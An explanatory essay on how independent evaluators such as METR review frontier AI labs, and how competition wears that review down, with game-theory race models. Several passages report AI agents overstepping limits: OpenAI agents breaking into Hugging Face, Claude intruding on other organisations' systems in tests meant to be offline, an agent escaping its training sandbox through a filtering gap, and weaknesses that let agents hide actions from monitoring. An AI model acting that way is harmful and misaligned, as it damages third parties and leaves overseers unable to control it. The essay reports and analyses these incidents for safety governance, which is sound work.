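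Interviews like these explain how a company can have a sincere ethics policy and ignore it in practice. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because a few dozen people who agree to talk may be unusually frustrated or unusually committed. The interviewees also can't know what their employers would have done without them. The interviews took place before frontier labs were releasing new models every few weeks, but launches matter more to these companies now, so the obstacle that Ali and colleagues described has probably grown.

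### Scoring companies from the outside

Scorecards cover more companies than interviews can, but they rely on what the companies disclose. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

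A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they looked for. The company may still have protected its weights, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences to thieves. A high score can overstate what a company does in practice. OpenAI's first place reflected how much it had disclosed, and the following summer its agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should publish how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

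The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, relies more on judgement. The institute collects evidence about each company, and a panel of independent experts grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, the experts considered 35 indicators for eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that might threaten humanity's survival.

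The institute grades companies repeatedly, so it can check whether they improve after criticism. OpenAI's grade rose from a C and Google DeepMind's from a C− in the five months after July 2025. But the institute had added indicators during that time, and the companies may have planned the improvements before they saw their grades. The institute also campaigns on AI, as it did with the pledge on autonomous weapons. Its grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose and have probably led some to disclose more, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether anyone at a lab made a different decision because of the grades.

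### How DeepMind released AlphaFold

The release of AlphaFold is one of the better-documented cases of a lab consulting outsiders before making a decision. By late 2020 the system was far more accurate than earlier methods, and DeepMind could have kept it private, sold access or given it away. Biologists badly wanted it, but better knowledge of proteins might also help someone design a toxin.

DeepMind's *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) says that the company consulted more than 30 experts in biology, security, ethics and safety, and that its internal review committee considered the release. In July 2021, DeepMind published the code and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database began with about 350,000 predicted structures and grew to more than 200 million within a year. Each prediction included an estimate of its reliability,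 without which a biologist might waste months on a wrong structure.

The experts' review may have made it possible for DeepMind to go ahead, although people usually look for the effect of review in refusals. A company worried about misuse has reason to hold back until people who understand the danger tell it that the risk is small. The experts gave their advice before the decision, on a question DeepMind had not settled. Neither was true when OpenAI briefed its well-being council on erotic chat.

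DeepMind was also under other pressure to release AlphaFold, however. Scientists were calling for the code, and a group at the University of Washington published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind's paper appeared. Keeping AlphaFold secret would therefore have gained DeepMind less than had seemed likely a few months earlier.

Google DeepMind consulted over 50 experts on the release of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, more than it had in 2021, but it published the paper without the code and offered a website with limits on use. Hundreds of scientists protested, and six months later the company released the code for academic work. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Alphabet owns, was using the new model commercially. Since DeepMind was less open in 2024 despite consulting more experts, its commercial interests probably had more to do with how open it was than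 the consultation did. The experts may still have shaped the details of both releases, particularly the precautions against misuse.

### Seeing the company's own evidence

An outsider who can read a lab's internal documents has less to infer from its public behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has come closer to having that access than most outsiders. Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed parts of several of them.

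METR has had some influence on what Anthropic writes. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published an updated review beside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. The two versions give outsiders a dated comparison, which they usually lack. But both versions concern Anthropic's argument, and Anthropic could argue better for the same conclusion without anyone changing how they handle a model.

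The next report appeared in August. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did try to cause a catastrophe. These claims are meant to work as layers, so that the risk can stay low even if one is partly wrong.

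Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

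Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said. But they thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reason for agreeing matters because a more capable model would remove the main protection.

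The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring, one of its layers of defence, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake. Anthropic may have had an honest reason for leaving the examples out, since showing how a model evaded monitoring might help someone repeat it.

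### More access and more redaction

Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced much wider access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

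Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine. METR's team meets that condition, but it relies on Anthropic for desks, accounts and permission to examine the company. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need both access and tests that others can repeat.

On 5 November, METR published its first results under fuller access in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This disagreement could matter more than the agreement about risk, because a company that misses its own early warning may start preparing too late, even if nothing has gone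 wrong yet.

In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed there that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

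The October review had little access but no redactions. The November study's wide access gave its conclusion a firmer basis, but most of its best evidence was redacted, so the public was less able to check it. Outside checking matters more here because METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might read the same material differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it. A second evaluator with the same access would help if it reached its conclusions separately.

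Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic difficulty, which is that companies do not usually make safety claims in a standard form that an auditor could find true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. If so, even an evaluator with full access would still rely largely on judgement. METR's reviews suggest that evaluators can find gaps in an argument by using judgement, but Cotra is right that judgement cannot replace evidence that other scientists can examine.

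### An incident Anthropic had missed

The clearest known effect of METR's work is that Anthropic found an incident it had missed while preparing material for METR, before METR had judged anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run offline, looking for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It disclosed three in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to give METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

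Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no incidents as serious beyond the four already known. Anthropic told the organisations affected.

This fits the definition of a change in practice well. Anthropic had already finished its search and published the result, so it had little reason to look again until it had to prepare files for an outsider. It might have found the fourth incident later by itself, and the only account is its own, but a company gains little by inventing a story in which it missed a break-in. METR's questions in an earlier review had a similar but smaller effect, helping Anthropic notice internal misunderstandings about whether its training made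 a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. In both cases the review helped Anthropic find something it had wanted to know, and neither shows what it would do if METR asked it to give up something valuable.

### The people inside whom reviewers depend on

Evaluators need employees who can tell them which files exist, what a strange result means and whom to ask next. These employees can also warn them when an official answer is incomplete. If these employees leave or become afraid to talk, evaluators can keep the same formal rights but learn much less.

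In August 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported that Chloé Bakalar was one of several prominent people to leave the company within a few weeks as worries about safety grew. Days later, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) reported that the company had closed the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

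Neither event proves that OpenAI did less safety work afterwards. People leave jobs for many reasons, and a company can move a team's tasks elsewhere, perhaps closer to the engineers who build the models. But an outside evaluator who had spent a year learning whom to contact would have to start again, as the ethics staff in the 2023 interviews did after each reorganisation.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn affected outside review more directly. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni were accused of sharing confidential company information. On 1 October, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two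 other oversight groups.

Korbak was METR's technical contact when OpenAI brought it in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report in late August. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during it.

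Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice dangerous intentions. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and coordinated with directors and senior executives. An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting, and OpenAI's technicians failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes.

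OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

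OpenAI's position is defensible in principle. A lab that shares secrets with evaluators has to control who sends what, because one careless message could expose a security flaw or another company's plans. Outsiders have also heard mostly from the researchers, who have an interest in the outcome. As the letter describes it, Wang's case did not involve an outside reviewer, so it doesn't fit the claim that OpenAI was punishing people for talking to one.

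The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Whoever answers METR's next question will know that the last contact lost his job and blames his dealings with METR. The safest response for that employee is to send less, ask a lawyer first and leave out anything METR did not request. Even if OpenAI kept every formal promise of access, METR would still miss details that a helpful employee would otherwise volunteer.

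Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see. They also asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI insists that its policies were already clear. It could support that claim by publishing the rules that applied during the Hugging Face investigation, with their dates. The remaining staff would then also know what they may tell METR.

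## Why competition wears review down: the argument and the replies

OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired was partly about how much staff may tell an outside evaluator. A company with no rivals could afford to be relaxed about that, and about how long the evaluator took. Frontier labs have rivals a few months behind them, and a lab that waits for a reviewer may lose customers or researchers in the meantime. Race pressure is the incentive to shorten or drop precautions because a rival may gain from any delay. The argument that it wears outside review down has four premises and a conclusion:

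1. Review that matters sometimes delays or forbids something valuable.
2. If one lab holds back, a rival will do the same thing anyway.
3. The reviewed lab bears the cost of holding back, while everybody shares the benefit.
4. The people who bear the cost can weaken the review.
5. Review therefore weakens as the race tightens.

The argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest or careless. A chief executive who sincerely wants outside review could still conclude that keeping it would let a company with worse safeguards take the market.

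### An invented example with two labs

Suppose two labs each decide whether to keep strict outside review. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the lab.

| | Lab B keeps review | Lab B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps review | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A drops review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B keeps its review, Lab A gets 3 points by keeping its own review and 4 by dropping it. If Lab B drops its review, Lab A gets 1 point by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. Lab A therefore does better by dropping review whatever Lab B does, and Lab B faces the same choice. So both labs drop review and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

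A penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a large customer, could take 1.5 from the payoff of any lab that drops its review. A lab that drops review while its rival keeps it would then get 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping it. If the rival drops review too, the lab would get 0.5 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Keeping review is better in both cases, so both labs keep it and get 3. Any penalty larger than 1 would have the same effect.

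The result changes if the penalty applies to Lab A alone. Lab A still does better by keeping review, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces no penalty, so it drops review and gets 4, while Lab A gets 1, the worst result in the table. A lab that gives its own reviewers real power, without assurance that its competitors will do the same, puts itself in Lab A's position. A country that regulates its own labs while a foreign competitor remains unregulated might put itself in the same position.

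### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Real labs can also be more or less careful, instead of simply keeping review or dropping it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman allowed for this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of a race to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their main assumptions:

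- Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, which represents how fast it could work if it took no precautions.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins.
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- A disaster is equally bad for everyone, and every team then gets 0.

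If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win, and when e is 1, losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. The leader chooses a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, and would then expect to get about s − d. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worth it when s − d is larger than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is larger than d/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of d/e and no more, which gives:

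chance of disaster = 1 − d/e, or zero if d is at least as large as e

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 60 percent. A larger lead also makes the race safer, because the leader can take more precautions and still win.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams (or full safety, if that figure is above 1). For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that means a safety level of one half and a 50 percent chance of disaster. The average lead is one third, so with full information the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent. This happens because teams cut their precautions sharply when they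 know the race is close, whereas without information they have to weigh a definite loss of safety against an uncertain gain in speed.

This is awkward for outside review because external evaluators measure how capable a lab's models are and often publish the results. A rival that learns it is only slightly behind may take more risks. But the model of the race does not include reviewers, and its teams cannot inspect each other's precautions or promise to be careful as long as the others are. Learning that a rival has kept its safeguards could lead labs to take fewer risks, even if learning about its capabilities would lead them to take more. Evaluators may therefore do more good by publishing details about safeguards than about capabilities.

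### What makes cooperation possible

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treat the race as a problem that companies and governments can change. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to the numbers in the invented example. Labs cooperate more easily when they gain a lot if everyone is careful (the 3) and lose a lot if nobody is (the 2). They also cooperate more easily when a careful lab loses little if its rival cheats (the 1) and the rival gains little by cheating (the 4). The fifth condition is each lab's trust that the others will cooperate.

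Trust makes no difference in the original example, because a lab does better by dropping review even if it is certain its rival will keep it. Trust starts to matter if the reward for dropping review alone falls below 3. Suppose this reward is 2.5 instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. A lab that expects its rival to keep review should now keep its own, for 3 instead of 2.5, and a lab that expects its rival to drop review should drop its own, for 2 instead of 1. It is therefore stable for both labs to keep review, and also for both to drop it. A lab should keep its review if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is more than two-thirds.

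Some writers think the real race is already closer to this version. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that this case overstates what the winner would gain and ignores how racing makes opponents race too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both are mainly about whether anyone should want to win a race to extremely powerful AI. A lab deciding whether to delay an ordinary product another three weeks faces a smaller danger and a more certain loss, so the prisoner's dilemma probably describes its choice better.

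Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that competitors' interests conflict more than they do. The release of ChatGPT suggests how harmful a mistaken belief about a rival can be. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and has said it chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that a rumour about a chatbot from Anthropic had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to release their own within weeks. If both accounts are right, OpenAI rushed its release to get ahead of a company that had decided not to release its chatbot yet.

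### What review costs

Safeguards use resources even when they don't stop anything. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs. The effect of a delay is harder to measure, but a lab that releases a model a month late loses some of the time when that model would have been the best available.

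The main objection to treating review as a cost is that it can also save a company money. OpenAI's safeguards failed to contain its agents in July, and the company then had to pause training twice. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An outside reviewer who had insisted on better containment in June might have cost the company less than the failure did.

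A delay is certain to set a lab back immediately, while the accident it prevents may never have happened anyway. Managers watching a competitor's launch date will tend to notice the delay more. The argument that competition wears review down requires only that good review sometimes calls for a delay, as it did when OpenAI's safety committee asked for at least two.

### Whether a rival would do it anyway

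The rush after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is the best-documented case of one lab's release weakening another company's review. In January 2023, The New York Times described a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google had also created a fast track, called the Green Lane, that pushed its fairness and ethics reviewers to approve technology more quickly. In April, Bloomberg reported that some of those reviewers had judged Google's chatbot, Bard, not ready for release, and that the head of their group had overruled them. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

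The reviewers were employees, but their work was similar to outside review. Google kept their team and its written principles, but the reviewers had less time and managers gave less weight to their objections. Competitive pressure can weaken a review body in this way without anyone closing it.

Since then, labs have revised their safety frameworks to account for what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

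The clause has a sensible rationale. If a criminal can already get instructions for a cyberattack from another company's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give them. The conditions are also fairly strict as written, and the duty to announce a change would let outsiders object. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. And if every lab had a clause like this one, the least careful lab could lead all the others to lower their standards, even if each stayed slightly more careful than that lab.

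Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts several of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with a promise to delay development if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

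Anthropic argued publicly that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that a single company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a foreign state, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

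This is close to the argument that opened the discussion, but it comes from a company that had tried to be an exception to it. The old promise was also the kind that race pressure should erode first, because it was burdensome and applied only to Anthropic. But the new version is more honest than a promise the company had come to expect to break. It also requires regular public risk reports, which METR has used to criticise the company.

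A rival's plans can change, however, and this is the weakest point in both companies' reasoning. "They will do it anyway" may be true of a chatbot feature that five companies can build in a month, but it is much less true of a model that only the leader can train, until the others catch up. Each lab's decision also influences the next lab's. Google shortened its reviews because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. If OpenAI had waited until the following summer, Google would have had less reason to hurry.

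### Who pays and who benefits

A lab that delays a model pays idle staff, loses sales and may lose its lead. If the delay prevents a catastrophe, everyone gains, including its competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which one disaster would hurt all the competitors, and finds that they race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A lab that expects its rival to go ahead will suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so the size of the disaster gives it little reason to wait and risk losing the prize for coming first.

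*To regulate or not* (2019) makes almost the opposite assumption, that the risk falls only on developers who ignore precautions. Careful developers in its model also pay a cost and move more slowly. But because each company bears the risk of its own carelessness, it has a selfish reason to be careful and may want reviewers to tell it where it is exposed.

Real accidents fall between the two. OpenAI itself suffered much of the damage from the Hugging Face attack, through the pauses and the harm to its reputation, but Hugging Face had not chosen to take any risk. Damage that is fairly small and can be traced to a lab gives that lab a self-interested reason to accept review. The worst outcomes give it much less reason, because no court could make a company pay for a catastrophe on the scale that its founders warned about.

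Restraint can also benefit the company that practices it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when new recruits say they joined because of one of the company's responsible practices, he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

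Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but some public evidence fits it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and lost a great deal of business, though a federal judge blocked much of the government's retaliation. By September Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that it was winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. At OpenAI, employees and investors objected to erotic chat.

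All these rewards depend on people noticing the restraint and caring about it. Recruits can compare companies' positions on autonomous weapons, but they are unlikely to know which lab gave its evaluators another two weeks. Staff can also push against restraint, as OpenAI's did when the board fired Altman in 2023.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different objection to the Race to the Top. Amodei says the strategy works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front. Mowshowitz replies that rivals then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. He thinks those precautions are inadequate, so copying them doesn't make up for the added speed. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

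### Who can weaken the review

Race pressure does more harm because the people who feel it usually have a lot of power over the reviewers. Google's managers could speed up their own reviewers, and Pichai could refuse to spin out DeepMind once its technology had become central to Google's products. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. OpenAI began revising its framework in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

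Such revisions can make a framework stricter. A company may learn from an accident that its rules were too weak, and there is nothing sinister about correcting them. But the company revises its rules while its competitors' models are on sale, and outsiders see only the finished text.

Some reviewers are protected from this pressure, for example by OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general and by the voting rules that shield Anthropic's directors from public shareholders. These arrangements are good evidence that the people burdened by review do not always control it. But each protects reviewers from only one source of pressure. Attorneys general do not attend the meetings where managers decide what to tell the committee, and Anthropic's founders, though shielded from shareholders, are themselves competing with other labs.

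How much a lab will do alone also seems to depend on how much it would lose by doing so. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic took the first immediately, committing to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The second step, which he said required coordination across the industry, included limits on how fast AI improves. The race argument would predict this division, since giving evaluators desks and accounts is an inconvenience, while a company that slowed down alone would give up part of its lead.

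### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its most important work, which would be surprising if review and restraint simply weakened as competition intensified.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the most serious level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models for two weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company said it wanted to make sure the technology was safe. 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a Chinese news report, added that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold,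 and that OpenAI was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. Altman said that the industry would eventually need common safety standards, and that OpenAI would act alone until it had them.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. By 11 September it had launched Astra. The first pause probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

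An AI agent caused the second pause on 20 September. While doing a search task for OpenAI inside a closed training environment, the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and stopped training and evaluating its newest models. ChatGPT and its developer services continued as normal. Before resuming training and evaluation on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

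These pauses are evidence against the claim that no lab can stop under competitive pressure. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable products while strong competitors continued, and said that it might do so again. But its own managers decided when each pause began and ended, and no outside reviewer is known to have ordered a pause or its end. Earlier in the year, the external evaluators METR and Redwood Research had run a pilot review and found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the evaluators had not verified this.

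Commercial reasons also made stopping easier for the company. A lab whose agents have just broken into another company risks lawsuits and regulation if it carries on. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips not training a new model may be able to serve customers, though no one has reported that this influenced OpenAI's decision.

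According to Siddiqui, Altman had also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, which might be hard to agree on. Employees were pressing for something similar. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes OpenAI's reply to one group, which accepted that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The wish to stop together fits the invented example, in which each lab gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if it holds back alone.

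### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a lab can hold back voluntarily, because no accident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic first wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

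Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that alongside the delay Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, and that the models already on sale were unaffected. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

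A six-week pause in pretraining is long for a lab but may do little to delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the pause to its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is small because Anthropic continued its research, and researchers can spend the six weeks on ideas that improve the next AI model.

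The 14-day wait may matter more, even though it sounds like less. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that researchers would carry on during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down could gain an extra year or two.

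These estimates come from a single model with very uncertain inputs, but they make the delay harder to interpret. If a six-week delay changes the arrival of dangerous AI by only three days, Anthropic may have given up much less than six weeks of its lead. The delay could still be worthwhile even if AI as a whole hardly slows down, since a company needs only a few weeks to improve its security, and a stolen model would help a reckless competitor much more than a short delay would help Anthropic's rivals.

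Readers of Amodei's announcement on LessWrong disagreed about his motives. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was expensive, and pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could slow down without falling behind, and the delay fits the race model quite well because the leader took more precautions when its lead was secure. An embedded evaluator could answer the question about motives by comparing the announcement with Anthropic's earlier training schedule.

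### Whether the race is an excuse

Critics of the labs doubt that competition forces them to build and sell powerful AI. They think the companies already want to, and that the race gives them a respectable reason. Karpf describes a contest for market share and investors' cash, and notes that the man calling for a slowdown runs the leading company. He concludes that governments should set the pace, because the industry cannot be trusted to police itself.

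A lab trapped by competition and a lab using competition as an excuse may behave the same way for years. They should differ when someone proposes a rule that binds every competitor. The trapped lab ought to support the rule it has been waiting for, while the other will find reasons to oppose it.

OpenAI did badly by this test in 2024. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from any company that trained a very large model and did business in the state. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill might drive talent out of California. These were legitimate objections to a state law. But the bill would have bound OpenAI's American competitors too, so fear of being the only company slowed down could not explain the opposition.

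By late 2026 the companies' public statements had changed. Amodei proposed federal legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and releases, and wanted states to remain free to go further. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the labs and for government measures that "shift incentives". It promised concrete proposals on pacing soon, so nobody could yet check whether they would require OpenAI to give anything up. Companies find it easier to support legislation in general than a specific bill with penalties.

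The excuse theory also does not easily explain some of the labs' actions. A company that only wanted cover for racing would not need to stop training for 11 days or invite evaluators who publish unfavourable reviews. But competition cannot explain some retreats, such as Google's removal of its rule on surveillance.

Both explanations are probably true to different degrees in different cases, and a company's leaders may not know which applies to them. An executive who already wants to release a model will find the argument about rivals unusually convincing, and can always name a rival. China makes the argument easier to make. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and no American reviewer or law can remove that concern. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei, but thinks it would probably need an agreement with China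 for the same reason.

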